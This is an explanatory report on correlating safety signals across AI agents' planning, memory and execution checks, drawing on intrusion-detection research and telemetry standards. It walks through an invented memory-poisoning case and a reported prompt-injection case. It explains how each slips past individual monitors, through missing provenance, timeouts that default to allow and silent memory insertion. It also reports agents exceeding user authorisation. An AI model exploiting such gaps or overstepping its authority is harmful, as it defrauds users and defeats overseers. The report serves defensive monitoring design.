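# Combining safety signals from planning, execution and memory in AI agents

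## How an agent plans, remembers and acts, and where safety checks sit

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses steps towards a goal and carries them out using tools, for example to search files, send email, run code or move money. Many agents also keep a memory that outlasts the conversation. Developers have put safety checks on planning, memory and execution, the parts of an agent that this report calls layers. A check is any rule, classifier or model that reads data from one layer and returns a verdict or a score, called a signal. Monitoring across layers combines these signals to detect risks that no check would flag alone.

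The subject has no settled name and no single literature. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) surveys part of it as "evidence tracing and execution provenance". *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) reviews another part under specification, verification and enforcement. Older work on intrusion detection uses the term "alert correlation" for a similar task. Most recent papers on agent memory use none of these terms.

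### One task from request to result

An agent runs in a simple loop, which Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes for OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. The program around the model puts the user's request into a prompt and sends it to the model, which outputs either an answer or a tool call. If it outputs a tool call, the program runs the tool, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model produces a message for the user. One request can lead to hundreds of tool calls. Codex also treats planning as a tool, which the model calls with a list of steps and an explanation. Nothing in the loop as Bolin describes it forces later tool calls to follow that plan.

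An agent with memory also retrieves stored information before it acts and saves new information afterward. In an invented case that includes all the steps, an employee asks an office agent to look up a supplier's delivery terms. The agent opens the supplier's web page, which someone has tampered with, and finds a notice of a new bank account. It stores the account as a "preference" for that supplier. Days later, the employee asks the agent to pay the month's invoices.

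- **Plan:** list the open invoices, look up each supplier's payment details, send the transfers, report back.
- **Memory retrieval:** the stored account comes up for this supplier.
- **Tool call:** a transfer to that account, within the agent's spending limit.
- **Result:** the bank confirms the payment.
- **Memory write:** the agent notes the invoice as paid, so next month the account will have a successful payment behind it.

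Each of the three checks passes its part, because each part looks ordinary by itself.

Microsoft (2026) describes a similar case. A finance agent processes every message that reaches an invoice mailbox, and an outsider's email contains hidden instructions to search the company's knowledge base and mail out the results. Microsoft's check blocks the search before it runs, which it can do because it receives the planned search and the email that triggered it in the same request. In the earlier invoice example, by contrast, several days and a memory entry separate the web page from the payment.

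### What a planning check reads

Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for building agents, lets a customer attach an outside monitor. Microsoft says the agent sends this monitor its plan before execution begins. More precisely, according to Microsoft's interface specification for developers, the agent calls the monitor before each tool use. The call contains the user's message, the tool's definition and the exact input values. It can also include recent chat messages, recent tool outputs, identifiers for the plan and the step, and the planner's "thought", a short explanation of why it selected the tool. The monitor replies with "block" or "allow" and may add a reason. If it takes longer than 1,000 milliseconds, the agent proceeds as if the reply had been "allow".

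Microsoft's sample request is to email a customer with a blind copy to an outside address, and the sample reply blocks it because of that address. The monitor can reach this verdict from the request alone. However, the specification has no field for the agent's later steps or for the origin of a value recalled from memory. For the invoice, the monitor would receive a request to pay, a sensible thought, an amount and an account number.

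Other planning checks return more than yes or no. Tri-Guard, the guard model in *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026), reads the proposed action plan and tool call and returns a decision to proceed, refuse or revise, with feedback for the revision. *TRACE* (2026) describes a training set for such guards in which researchers inserted a risk into harmless courses of action and labelled each result with a risk type and sometimes an explanation. Training on this data teaches a guard to detect inserted risks. The invoice plan has no inserted risk and is identical to the plan the agent would make for an honest supplier.

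### What a memory check reads

An old memory entry regains its influence when the agent retrieves it. *The Price of Safety* (2026) points out that agents rank memories by similarity to the current query and never by trust, so a planted entry can rank as high as a genuine one. Defences can act when the agent writes an entry, when it reads one back, or just before the entry affects a decision.

*When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) combines the first two. A saving policy governs what enters the store. At retrieval, a language model checks each recalled entry against the current query and removes those that are irrelevant, contain embedded instructions or make external claims that nobody can verify. That last criterion might catch the bank account if the entry still looked like a claim from outside, but when it is saved as a "preference", it looks like something the user decided.

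A check that runs when an entry is written to memory has even less information. According to *MemPoison* (2026), it can use the candidate record, the channel the record came through and the current state of the memory, but not what the agent will later do with the entry. Some of these checks return a score. For example, the one in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) lowers an entry's trust score for suspicious phrases and dangerous code, and stores the entry only if the score stays above a threshold. An entry with a supplier's name and an account number would incur neither penalty. According to *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026), the general difficulty is that the agent stores a harmful entry because it looks like a valid fact or policy.

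Cryptographic signatures don't solve this problem. *Proof-of-Execution Memory* (2026) notes that a signature proves which component wrote an entry, but not that the entry is true. In the invoice example, the agent itself wrote the entry and was fully authorized to do so.

A rule against storing payment details from the web would stop the theft at this step, and an operator of a payments agent should probably have one. But rules like this only cover harms that someone anticipated.

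### What an execution check reads

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an execution check in its coding agent, Claude Code. A classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, and allows or blocks each action that simpler rules have not already let through. A fast first stage gives a yes or no, and a second stage reasons at length about any action the first one flags. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can look for a safer route. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced auto mode, which includes this check, as the default for new sessions on several paid plans from August.

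Anthropic withholds the agent's own prose and all tool outputs from the classifier, because the prose might sway the classifier toward a bad decision and planted instructions arrive through tool outputs. As a result, the classifier lacks provenance, the record of where a piece of data came from. If the agent tries to cancel a job that the user never named, the classifier can't tell whether the agent found the job in a query or made it up. The same is true of an account number. The classifier could block the transfer because the user never named the account, but it would then also block payments to every honest supplier whose account the user hadn't named.

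More context helps a guard only with the events that context includes. The guard in *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) receives the original request, the complete arguments of the proposed call and up to 20 earlier steps, but not the model's reasoning or the text of retrieved skills (stored instructions for particular jobs). Twenty steps usually won't include a web page from last week. This guard also treats a timeout or an error as a block, the opposite of the Copilot Studio rule.

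### How often a check is wrong

If a check flags 83 of 100 harmful actions, its *hit rate* is 83% and its *miss rate* is 17%. If it also flags 4 of 1,000 harmless actions, its *false-alarm rate* is 0.4%. The *base rate* is the share of all actions, flagged or not, that are harmful.

Anthropic published those percentages for the Claude Code classifier. The false-alarm rate comes from 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff. The miss rate comes from only 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user authorised. The classifier missed about nine of them, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 9% and 30%. On 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out, the classifier missed 5.7%.

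The share of alerts that are real depends on the base rate of harmful actions. Suppose 100 of 100,000 actions are harmful, and the check flags 83 of them along with about 400 harmless ones. Roughly one alert in six is then real. If only 10 of the 100,000 were harmful, the same check would produce about one real alert in fifty.

A hit rate means very little without a false-alarm rate. *MemPoison* includes a control that rejects every memory update, which gives it a perfect hit rate but makes the memory useless. *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) has a milder form of this problem. It asked models of the 2024 generation and DeepSeek-R1 whether 328 recorded courses of action were risky, and they answered yes 78.2% of the time on average. But all 328 were risky, so a model that always answered yes would have scored 100%. The paper's other result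 is more robust and explains why developers use separate checks. When the models were placed in the same situations as agents, they acted safely in only 13.3% of cases on average.

### Two meanings of "correlation"

Correlating signals means linking records that belong to the same course of action. Microsoft's interface has a "correlation ID" for this purpose, a code that travels with a request so that people can trace it. In this report, *joining* means linking signals in this way, and the *correlator* is the component that joins them and decides whether they add up to an alert.

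Statisticians, however, call two checks correlated if they tend to err on the same cases. The term for this is *dependence*. Unlike joining, which an engineer builds, dependence is a property of the checks. It is usually unwelcome, because a second check adds little if it misses what the first one missed.

Figures from Anthropic give a small example. The company showed 1,053 paid testers one clearly dangerous command each, in the middle of a coding session, and ran its classifier on the same commands. The published counts imply this table:

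| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers rejected 13.6% of all the commands. If their errors were independent of the classifier's, they should have rejected about 16 of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, but they rejected only 6. That gap is larger than chance would usually produce, and one plausible reason is that some commands look harmless to both people and classifiers. The study took place in a test environment and concerns Anthropic's own product. It also compares a person with a classifier at a single layer, so it doesn't show how strongly errors are correlated between checks on different layers.

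Safety checks are probably more likely to fail together in some designs than in others. Tang and colleagues built a checker from the same model that drives the agent, so the two are likely to miss the same problems. Anthropic argues that its classifier and a separate probe, which scans tool outputs for planted instructions, are much harder to defeat together than individually, because the classifier never receives the text that may have misled the agent.

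### Defences in isolation

*A Survey on Autonomy-Induced Security Risks in Large Model-Based Agents* (Su, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reviewed published defences layer by layer and concluded that "most operate in isolation". For memory, it found little transparency about how agents update their stores, and unsafe content that persists from one session to the next. For execution, it found fragile enforcement across chains of tools, with few sandboxes or ways to undo an action. It also found no standard way to pass meaning securely from one module to another.

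Their planning gap, by contrast, concerns stable planning when the environment changes and the reward signal is noisy. This problem comes from reinforcement learning (training by reward) and has little bearing on an office agent that writes its plan in ordinary sentences.

This assessment is based on reading the literature, not on measurement, and parts of it are out of date. Execution checks now ship by default, and some designs had already connected their checks at the time. *SafeMind* (2025) gives a robot-style agent separate task, plan and action checks, and the action check sends corrections back to whichever module caused the problem. But its benchmark pairs single instructions with an image, so nothing in it carries over from one day to the next. *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a review of 38 studies, still raises the complaint, warning that enforcement may block single unsafe actions without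 settling whether the whole task is safe.

Su and colleagues propose a remedy, a single architecture in which the agent maximises its expected reward while several kinds of expected cost each stay within a budget:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t C_k(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le d_k \ \text{ for every } k.$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent's way of choosing actions, $R$ is the reward for action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, $C_k$ is the cost of type $k$, $d_k$ is the budget for that cost, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which gives later steps less weight. The state includes the agent's memory, and the sums run over the whole course of action, so harm that builds up over many steps counts against the budget. The survey proposes this design but reports no experiments with it. In the invoice example, the design would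 also need a cost function that assigns the transfer a high cost, and the right cost depends on where the account number came from.

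## How computer security learned to join alerts

Around 2000, operators of computer networks faced the problem of isolated defences. An intrusion detection system, or sensor, reads low-level events such as network packets, operating-system calls or lines in a web server's log. It raises an alert when an event matches the description of a known attack or departs from a profile of normal activity. Because sensors react to low-level events, one attack can set off many alerts, and two sensors on the same route both report the same packets. Many alerts are also correct but useless, for example when a worm written for Microsoft's web server tries to infect a machine that runs the Apache web server instead.

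For *A Comprehensive Approach to Intrusion Detection Alert Correlation* (2004), Valeur, Vigna and colleagues used alerts from the outside link of a US Air Force research network. According to course notes on the paper, there were about 5.3 million alerts in four months, or roughly 44,000 a day. As far as the team knew, none of the attacks behind these alerts had succeeded.

Researchers responded with alert correlation, which meant joining alerts to give an operator a short account of each attack instead of a long list of symptoms.

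### From seven alerts to one

The pipeline that Valeur and colleagues built has ten steps. They explain it with an invented attack on a Linux machine running Apache, which produces seven alerts:

| Alert | Sensor | What it reports |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Network | A worm tries to exploit Microsoft's web server |
| 2 and 3 | Two network sensors | Someone scans the machine for open ports |
| 4 | Network | The same outsider exploits a flaw in Apache |
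| 5 | Web server log | Apache receives a malformed request |
| 6 and 7 | Host | Someone on the machine tries twice to gain administrator rights |

The first two steps process every raw alert and discard none. One translates the alerts into a common format, so the two scan alerts, which the sensors named differently, get the same name. The other fills in missing times, sources and targets, and labels each alert with a type of attack, such as reconnaissance or break-in. Later steps fail without this work. On one data set of staged attacks, the pipeline found six multi-step attacks with this step and none without it.

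Next, fusion merges duplicates. Two alerts are duplicates if they come from different sensors within two seconds and match on every attribute they share. Alerts 2 and 3 become one "meta-alert", which keeps references to both. Fusion cut the number of alerts by 28% on recordings from a hacking competition, where two sensors covered most of the traffic. It had nothing to merge in the two data sets with a single sensor.

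The verification step tests whether an attack could have worked. It scans the target for the weakness that the attack exploits, and tags the alert as unsuccessful if the weakness is absent. This step filters out the worm alert. The team tested verification on two decoy machines exposed to the internet for ten days. It tagged 97.3% of 185,185 alerts on the Linux machine as unsuccessful, and 96.5% of 74,935 on the Windows machine. The team had scan scripts for 553 of the 642 attack types it saw, so it could not verify some alerts.

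Thread reconstruction then merges alerts that have the same source and target and occur within 120 seconds of each other. In the example, it merges the Apache exploit with the scan, and alert 6 with alert 7. In a student competition where teams guessed passwords by brute force, this step alone reduced the number of alerts by 99%.

Session reconstruction is the closest precedent for joining signals across an agent's layers, because it links sensors that watch different things. A network sensor reports addresses and ports, whereas a host sensor reports processes and users, so their alerts may have no useful field in common. The pipeline links them using a table of which process listens on which port. For example, Apache listens on port 80, so the pipeline links the malformed request in alert 5 to the exploit sent to that port. Only one data set came with such a table. The reduction in alerts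 was small, but an operator could now follow an attack from the network into the machine.

Focus recognition groups alerts that show one machine attacking many others or many attacking one. It shortened the list of alerts considerably on most data sets, but it finds nothing to group in the example. Multi-step correlation compares the remaining alerts with patterns that experts wrote in advance. One pattern is a scan, then a break-in, then an attempt to gain administrator rights, with no more than 20 minutes between related alerts. In the example, this step merges all the remaining alerts into one. The last two steps add the likely effects on other services and rank the alert by the importance of its target. The team could not test the effects step on any of the data sets, and it tried ranking only with a policy it called very naive.

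These percentages measure how much shorter the list became, not whether the right alerts stayed on it. No data set had an answer key detailed enough to check each step, so the team inspected the output by hand and found it consistent with the written descriptions of the attacks, where those existed.

### Three ways to link alerts

The simplest way to link two alerts is by how similar they are. Valdes and Skinner, in *Probabilistic Alert Correlation* (2001), compare only the features that two alerts have in common, and a single adjustable parameter sets how closely they must match. This requires no theory of how attacks unfold, and it tolerates small differences between sensors. But different stages of an attack often produce very different alerts. A port scan and a change of user rights on the target have little in common except the machine, and loosening the match enough to link them would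 also link unrelated alerts.

Known scenarios solve that problem by listing the stages in advance. The system can follow an attack from one stage to the next, and an operator can read the result easily. But someone must have foreseen the sequence, and a lost record can break it. In the pipeline's scan-and-break-in pattern, for example, only a reconnaissance alert can start a new case. Valeur and colleagues expected to find multi-step attacks in the Air Force data but found none, because the scan alerts lacked the addresses of the scanned machines. They suspected a mistake in exporting the data.

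A third method, which Peng Ning and colleagues developed, describes each type of attack separately. Cui (2002), in *A Toolkit for Intrusion Alerts Correlation Based on Prerequisites and Consequences*, built tools for it in a thesis that Ning supervised. The prerequisite of an alert is what must be true for the attack to succeed, and the consequence is what may be true if it does. In simplified notation, with $P$ for prerequisites and $C$ for consequences, an earlier alert $a$ links to a later alert $b$ if

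$$C(a) \cap P(b) \neq \varnothing.$$

For instance, a scan may reveal a vulnerable Apache server, which the Apache exploit requires. The method can link the two alerts even though nobody wrote down the whole sequence, so it can assemble attacks that no scenario covers. Cui's thesis adds the conjecture that linked alerts are more likely to be true than unlinked ones. In the experiments, considering only linked alerts significantly reduced the share of false ones.

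The obvious drawback is that someone has to define the conditions for every type of alert. Frédéric Cuppens and Alexandre Miège, who used a similar scheme, tried to generate the linking rules automatically. Valeur and colleagues object that such rules may link alerts that are close or similar only by chance. They also question the practice of discarding every alert that links to nothing, because it relies on the assumption that a real attack always triggers more than one alert, and they knew of no data to support that. If a sensor misses the middle of an attack, the remaining alerts may not link up.

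Attackers can also set off a flood of alerts on purpose. *Data Reduction in Intrusion Alert Correlation* points out that these extraneous alerts can fill the output graph and hide the structure of a genuine attack.

### HOLMES: following data through the operating system

All three methods start from alerts that a sensor has already raised. Another approach records operating system activity and looks for attacks in the flow of data. *HOLMES* (Milajerdi, Gjomemo and colleagues, 2018) uses this approach to detect long, targeted intrusions, whose steps may be weeks or months apart.

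HOLMES turns the operating system's audit log into a provenance graph. The nodes are things such as processes, files and network connections. Each edge is an operation, such as reading a file or starting a process, and points in the direction information flows. Rules then pick out suspicious steps and assign each to one of seven stages of an attack: initial compromise, establishing a foothold, gaining privileges, internal reconnaissance, moving to other machines, completing the mission and cleaning up.

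Most of the rules match ordinary events. When a process reads from an address that isn't on a trusted list, HOLMES records a possible initial compromise of low severity. Reading a password file counts as reconnaissance, but only if information could have flowed to the reader from an earlier compromise. Sending data to an untrusted address counts as completing the mission only if both a compromise and reconnaissance came before. These conditions link the events regardless of how much time separates them. HOLMES extracted 86 suspicious steps from one five-day log of about 3 million events.

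Each connected group of steps receives a score. HOLMES takes the most severe step in each stage $i$ and converts its severity to a number $S_i$: 2 for low, 6 for medium, 8 for high and 10 for critical. A stage with no match gets 1. The system raises an alarm if

$$\prod_{i=1}^{7} S_i^{\,w_i} \ge \tau,$$

where $\tau$ is the threshold and the weights $w_i$ rise from 1.1 for the first stage to 1.7 for the last. The team chose a product because it separated attacks from harmless activity better than the sums it tried. With these weights, a single step can score at most $10^{1.7}$, or about 50, however severe it is. An alarm therefore needs several stages, which makes HOLMES a clear example of detecting a risk that no single signal reveals.

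The first tests used recordings from a programme of DARPA, the US defence research agency. A professional team of attackers staged nine intrusions on seven machines running Windows, Linux and FreeBSD, amid ordinary activity such as browsing and software updates. The logs covered 20 days, and less than 0.001% of their volume came from the attacks. The highest score for harmless activity was 338. The lowest for an attack was

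$$10^{1.1} \times 2^{1.2} \times 6^{1.7} \approx 608,$$

which belonged to an unfinished intrusion that did no damage. Most complete attacks scored in the hundreds of thousands or millions.

Any threshold between 338 and 608 separates the two groups perfectly. But the team chose its threshold after seeing these scores, so the perfect result is weak evidence of how well the method would work on new data. A two-week live test is better evidence, because the team fixed all settings beforehand and didn't know what the attackers would do. The team observed no missed attacks. The false alarms came from administrators who logged in from untrusted addresses and then took powerful but legitimate actions. Another two weeks of harmless activity produced no false alarms.

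The threshold in the live test was 1,378, higher than before because the test network also allowed attackers to move between machines. It would have missed the unfinished intrusion from the first tests, which scored low because it hadn't got far. An operator would presumably want to hear about an intrusion that early. The live test was also part of the same programme and ran on a simulated company network, so the false-alarm rate in a real company could be quite different.

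### Dependency explosion

Tracking information flow works well when a process starts, does one job and stops. But a web server may run for months, read requests from thousands of strangers and write to many files. The audit log records the server's inputs and outputs, but usually not which input affected which output, so a cautious analyst has to assume that every output depends on every earlier input. When other processes read those outputs, their own outputs become suspect too, until almost everything on the machine appears to depend on the attack, a problem called dependency explosion.

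In an example from Milajerdi and colleagues, an attacker controls a web server that writes to an error log. An administrator later opens the log with a separate program. Information has flowed from the attacker to that program, yet the program has no part in the attack.

HOLMES discounts such links using the path factor, the smallest number of processes an attacker would have to control, directly or through their descendants, to control the whole flow. A child process of the web server has a path factor of 1, because whoever controls the parent controls the child. The program that reads the log has a path factor of 2, because the attacker would need to break into it separately. In the tests, HOLMES rejected only links with a path factor above 3, so the log reader would still have counted as linked.

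HOLMES also creates a new version of a process or file whenever an input changes what it depends on, so a file written before an attack isn't treated as suspicious because of the attack. The system learns from attack-free recordings which suspicious-looking steps are routine, and how many bytes they normally transfer. For example, a web server may read the password file once when it starts. If a compromised server later reads the file again to steal it, the total exceeds the normal amount, and HOLMES doesn't ignore the read. When the team switched off either the learning or the path factor, the scores for attacks and harmless activity moved closer together.

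Milajerdi and colleagues describe three earlier systems, BEEP, ProTracer and MPI, that divide a long-running process into smaller units of work, so that an output depends only on the inputs to its own unit. These systems need training runs and changes or annotations to the program's code. Tracking data inside the process is even more precise but slows the program down.

### What carries over to agents

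Most of these methods are also useful for monitoring agents. An agent's checks need a common format too, and several alerts about one tool call should count as one. The counterpart to the table of ports and processes in the invoice example would be a record connecting the web page to the memory entry and the entry to the payment. Without that record, the monitor would have to infer the connection from similarity or timing. Timing would miss it, because the payment came days after the web page and the pipeline's longest time window is 20 minutes. Links based on data flow, as in HOLMES, have no time limit.

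The rules of HOLMES would transfer less well. They recognise steps by file names, commands and network addresses, whereas an agent's steps depend on the meaning of sentences. Saving a bank account as a supplier "preference" is just a database write at the operating-system level. The payment request goes to the company's own bank, presumably a trusted address, so it wouldn't match the rule for completing the mission. Recognising these steps requires interpreting the text, usually with another language model, which makes its own errors. Prerequisites and consequences may be easier to adapt, because one could write a rule that a payment requires an account number and that a memory write can supply one. But saving an honest supplier's new account and then paying it would match the same rule.

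Dependency explosion is probably worse in agents. One model reads the web page, writes the memory, makes the plan and calls the bank. When this all happens within a single process, as it often does, every action has a path factor of 1, and the measure cannot separate strong links from weak ones. An agent's work is easier to split into units than a web server's because each user request is a natural unit, but memory undoes part of that benefit by carrying text from one unit to the next. Inside a unit, everything in the prompt may have influenced the next tool call, and a log of inputs and outputs cannot show which parts did.

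HOLMES also assumes that the attacker hasn't compromised the core of the operating system, which writes the audit log, and that the machine was clean at the start. The program around a language model runs its tool calls, so it can keep a similar log of them. But the stated plan and the wording of a memory entry come from the model, which a planted instruction may already have influenced. An agent also may not start clean, because someone may have poisoned its memory earlier.

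An AI agent may exceed its authority without an attacker being involved. Nearly all of HOLMES's rules for later stages, however, require an earlier compromise from outside. Rules for detecting Anthropic's 52 cases of agents exceeding their authority would need some other starting point, such as a mismatch between the user's request and the agent's action.

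## What the shared records must contain

The invoice theft involves two tasks, several days apart, linked by a single memory entry. A correlator can detect the theft on the day of the payment only if it has records of where the account number came from. Such records are *telemetry*, the data that a running system produces about its own work. Engineers usually organise telemetry into *traces*, which each record one task, and *spans*, which each record one timed operation within a task, such as a tool call.

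An invented log for the example could look like this:

| Span | Trace | Parent | Operation | Details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Monday | none | Agent starts task | Request for delivery terms |
| 2 | Monday | 1 | Tool call: open web page | Page address, text of the page |
| 3 | Monday | 1 | Memory write | Entry M7: account number; author: agent; source: span 2 |
| 4 | Monday | 3 | Memory check | Version 2, score 0.1, allow |
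| 5 | Friday | none | Agent starts task | Request to pay invoices |
| 6 | Friday | 5 | Plan | Four steps |
| 7 | Friday | 5 | Memory retrieval | Query, entry M7 |
| 8 | Friday | 5 | Tool call: transfer | Amount, account number |
| 9 | Friday | 8 | Execution check | Version 5, score 0.2, allow |

A correlator starts from the transfer in span 8 and finds the same account number in M7, which the agent retrieved in span 7. Span 3 records M7's creation, and M7's source is the web page in span 2. An account number that came from an open web page is a good reason to ask a person before making the payment.

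### What is lost without each field

Task identifiers separate the jobs that an agent runs at the same time. If the agent is also updating another supplier's details on Friday, a log without task identifiers mixes the two jobs, and the correlator can't match retrievals to payments. A session identifier groups the tasks of one conversation. It would link the request for delivery terms to the payment if the employee asked for both in the same chat, but not if she opened a new chat on Friday. Agent identifiers matter when several agents share a memory. If a purchasing agent stored the account and a payments agent used it, an investigator without these identifiers might search only the payments agent's history, which contains no web page.

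Parent-child links record which operation started which. Friday's task may include thirty retrievals and thirty transfers, all with the same parent, as in the log above. Only the account number then links M7 to one payment. If M7 held a vaguer instruction, such as "pay this supplier early", there would be no number to match, and a conservative correlator would have to treat all thirty payments as suspect. A program can avoid this by opening a separate span for each invoice, with its own retrieval and transfer inside.

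Timestamps alone can't establish the order of events, because the agent, the memory database and the bank each have their own clock. If the database's clock runs three seconds fast, the retrieval may appear to come after the transfer, and the correlator would rule out M7 as an influence on the payment. It is safer to have the program that drives the agent number the steps in sequence, since it starts every one. After the transfer, the agent also notes in memory that the invoice was paid. If that note comes before the transfer in the log, the account seems to have had a good payment history before any money left.

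Each memory entry needs an author and a source. M7's author is the agent, so only its source identifies the web page. *From Agent Traces to Trust* also separates what influenced an action from what supports it, because a false memory entry can cause an action without supporting it. The web page influenced the payment, so the log should link them, but the correlator shouldn't count that link as confirmation of the account. Agents may also merge or summarise old entries. If the agent merges M7 into a "supplier profile" over the weekend, the profile needs a link to M7 so that the payment can still be traced to the web page.

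If the log omitted the retrieval in span 7, the correlator would have a record of M7 but no evidence that the agent used it on Friday. If the log omitted the tool call's arguments, the correlator would have evidence only that the agent made a transfer within its limit. The log has to hold the arguments themselves because the agent's description of the call could be "paid the supplier as usual".

A record of each check should include the check's name and version, its score, its threshold, its verdict and what the agent did next. If the operator replaces the memory check, a score of 0.1 from the new version may mean something different from a 0.1 from the old one. The operator can also use the version number to find entries that only the old check has examined and run the new one on them.

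The log should record the actions each check allows as well as those it flags. Anthropic could compare its testers with its classifier only because it had a verdict from each on every command, including the commands both let through. If the log held only alerts, nobody could measure how often the checks fail together.

When there is no alert, the check may have found nothing, failed to answer, or never run. Copilot Studio treats a late reply as "allow", so an overloaded monitor has the same effect on the agent as one that approves. A record of every request to a check, with "no reply" as a possible result, would let the correlator determine whether anything had examined the transfer.

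### OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI

Developers can use existing formats for most of these fields. OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that provides a common way to emit and transport telemetry, and its *semantic conventions* define the fields' names and meanings. Without such conventions, according to Arize's *OpenInference Semantic Conventions*, one team might call a field `prompt`, another `input.text` and another `messages[0].content`. Arize uses a rival convention, OpenInference, and converts OpenTelemetry's fields when they arrive. Datadog's *OpenTelemetry News* (2026) describes a new converter from OpenInference to OpenTelemetry.

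In OpenTelemetry's conventions, each span has an operation name, such as `invoke_agent` for an agent run, `execute_tool` for a tool call or `retrieval` for a search in a data store. The list in OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* registry has no operation for planning or memory. However, *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the project's newer repository has both. Wang writes for TrueFoundry, which sells software for routing and monitoring AI traffic.

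*Add semantic conventions for GenAI agent planning operation* (Krishnachaitanyakc, 2026) proposed a plan operation in April, on the grounds that planning has its own duration, errors and place among the parent-child links. The proposal added no new fields. A plan span would therefore record that the agent planned on Friday and how long it took, but the four steps would have to come from the model's recorded output.

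Session identifiers are less reliable than trace identifiers. According to OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, the code that emits the telemetry should fill in a conversation identifier when it has one "readily available". Developers who manage the chat history themselves may add it with their own code. But Honeycomb, which sells tools for analysing telemetry, requires the identifier on every span in a conversation because it uses it to group them. An application can therefore follow OpenTelemetry's rules and still produce spans that Honeycomb can't group. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* likewise requires agent identifiers only "if applicable".

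When one service calls another, the W3C Trace Context standard keeps their spans in one trace. The caller sends the IDs of the trace and its current span with the request, and the receiving service records its work as a child of that span. Wang reports that OpenTelemetry's conventions extend this to the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools, though not every MCP product emits the spans yet. In the invoice example, the bank's payment tool could then add its records to Friday's trace.

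But these identifiers travel with requests, and M7 sits in a database for four days between requests. Monday's trace ends when the agent answers the employee, and Friday's trace starts with a new identifier. Unless the agent's program saved Monday's identifiers with M7, nothing in Friday's trace points back to the web page.

The conventions do little to fill this gap in memory lineage, the history of where an entry came from. OpenTelemetry's registry states that each document in a `retrieval` span should have at least an identifier and a relevance score, but it doesn't call for an author, source or date. A correlator can use the identifier to look up the original write if the record of that write still exists and has the same identifier. Frameworks can also make memory hard to distinguish from other data. LangChain, which many developers use to build agents, has one retriever interface for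 both document search and memory search, so a recording tool can't distinguish the two unless the developer marks them.

The closest match for the results of checks is an evaluation event, which holds the name of a measure, a score, a label and an explanation. The registry's examples, such as "Relevance", concern the quality of answers. A developer could write "block" in the label, since whoever builds the evaluator chooses the possible values. However, the registry has no evaluation fields for the check's version, its threshold, the action that followed or a failure to reply. Developers can add their own fields for these, but the records of two products would then differ again, as they did before the conventions existed.

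Sources disagree about whether the conventions are finished. OpenTelemetry's older pages give the status of the agent conventions as "Development", and a notice, OpenTelemetry's *Moved*, refers readers to a separate repository. Wang dates the move to June 2026 and found the repository still in development, with no official release, on 21 August. Business Tech Navigator, a news site, describes a release of a stable specification, but OpenTelemetry's own pages don't support that. In May, OpenTelemetry as a whole reached the highest maturity level of the foundation that hosts it, but that level doesn't apply to individual conventions.

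Field names still change, which matters for records that span weeks. For example, `gen_ai.system` has become `gen_ai.provider.name`. OpenTelemetry also tells developers of older recording tools not to switch to new names by default, so two parts of the same agent may use different names for the same field. If an operator upgrades while the records are being collected, the correlator has to handle both names.

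### When the log has no retrieval

In many agents, the framework (the program around the model) searches the memory store and inserts the results into the prompt before the model runs. The agent makes no tool call for this, so a log that contains only its tool calls doesn't include span 7.

Leong (2026), in *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning*, studied test attacks in which text planted in an agent's memory led the agent to send information to an attacker by email or by sharing a document. Leong asked whether a monitor that reads only tool calls could recognise these attacks from a simple pattern, a retrieval followed by a send.

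When a logged memory tool was the only way to reach the planted text, a retrieval preceded all 289 successful attacks eligible for the analysis. Leong acknowledges that this is almost true by definition, because an agent can't use an address it hasn't read. The tests show that it held in practice for four models, both with memory tools that looked up exact names and with tools that searched by meaning. It doesn't always hold. In another group of tests, 7 of 40 successful attacks went to an attacker's address other than the planted one, which can happen if, for example, the model guesses an address from the names of stored entries.

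Zero exceptions in 289 attacks is also less precise than it sounds, because the attacks came from only 87 different scenario configurations, in eight groups of tests. If the attacks were independent, the true rate of exceptions would probably be below about 1%. After allowing for repeated scenarios, Leong's upper limits for the groups range from 10% to 35%, and no group's results were enough to certify the 10% limit that Leong had set in advance.

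The pattern did not appear when the framework inserted the planted text silently. Leong rebuilt a published attack called MINJA and ran it on GPT-4.1. The pattern appeared in all 80 successful attacks that went through a memory tool and in none of the 141 that used silent insertion. In another comparison, with standard agent software, it appeared in 39 of 39 cases with a memory tool and 0 of 57 with silent insertion. Leong treats the MINJA result as only indicative because it rests on few distinct scenarios.

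These zeros don't measure how often real attacks would escape a monitor. In all the tests with silent insertion, the searchable memory didn't contain the planted text, so the agent couldn't have retrieved it with a tool. In an earlier version of the paper, Leong attributed the zeros to agents skipping retrieval when the text was already in the prompt. Leong tested this by keeping the text in the prompt and varying only what the memory contained. The model retrieved the planted text in all 108 runs where the memory held it and in none of the 108 where it didn't. GPT-4.1 produced the same counts, and Leong withdrew the earlier explanation.

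In the GPT-4.1 test, Leong could verify the order of the calls in only 184 of 324 sessions, because the model can output several tool calls in one batch. A log should record which calls share a batch, because the model writes all of them before it sees any of their results. A retrieval therefore can't have influenced a send in the same batch, whatever their timestamps.

Harmless work produces the same pattern, which is a more serious problem for a detector. An agent that looks up a colleague's address to send a legitimate email also retrieves something before sending. Across 13 models and 4,160 runs, the false-alarm rate ranged from 24.7% to 57.6%. If 1% of sessions were attacks, at most 3.85% of the alarms would be correct. The pattern is also a very weak sign of whether an attack worked, since it appeared every time even for some models against which no attack succeeded.

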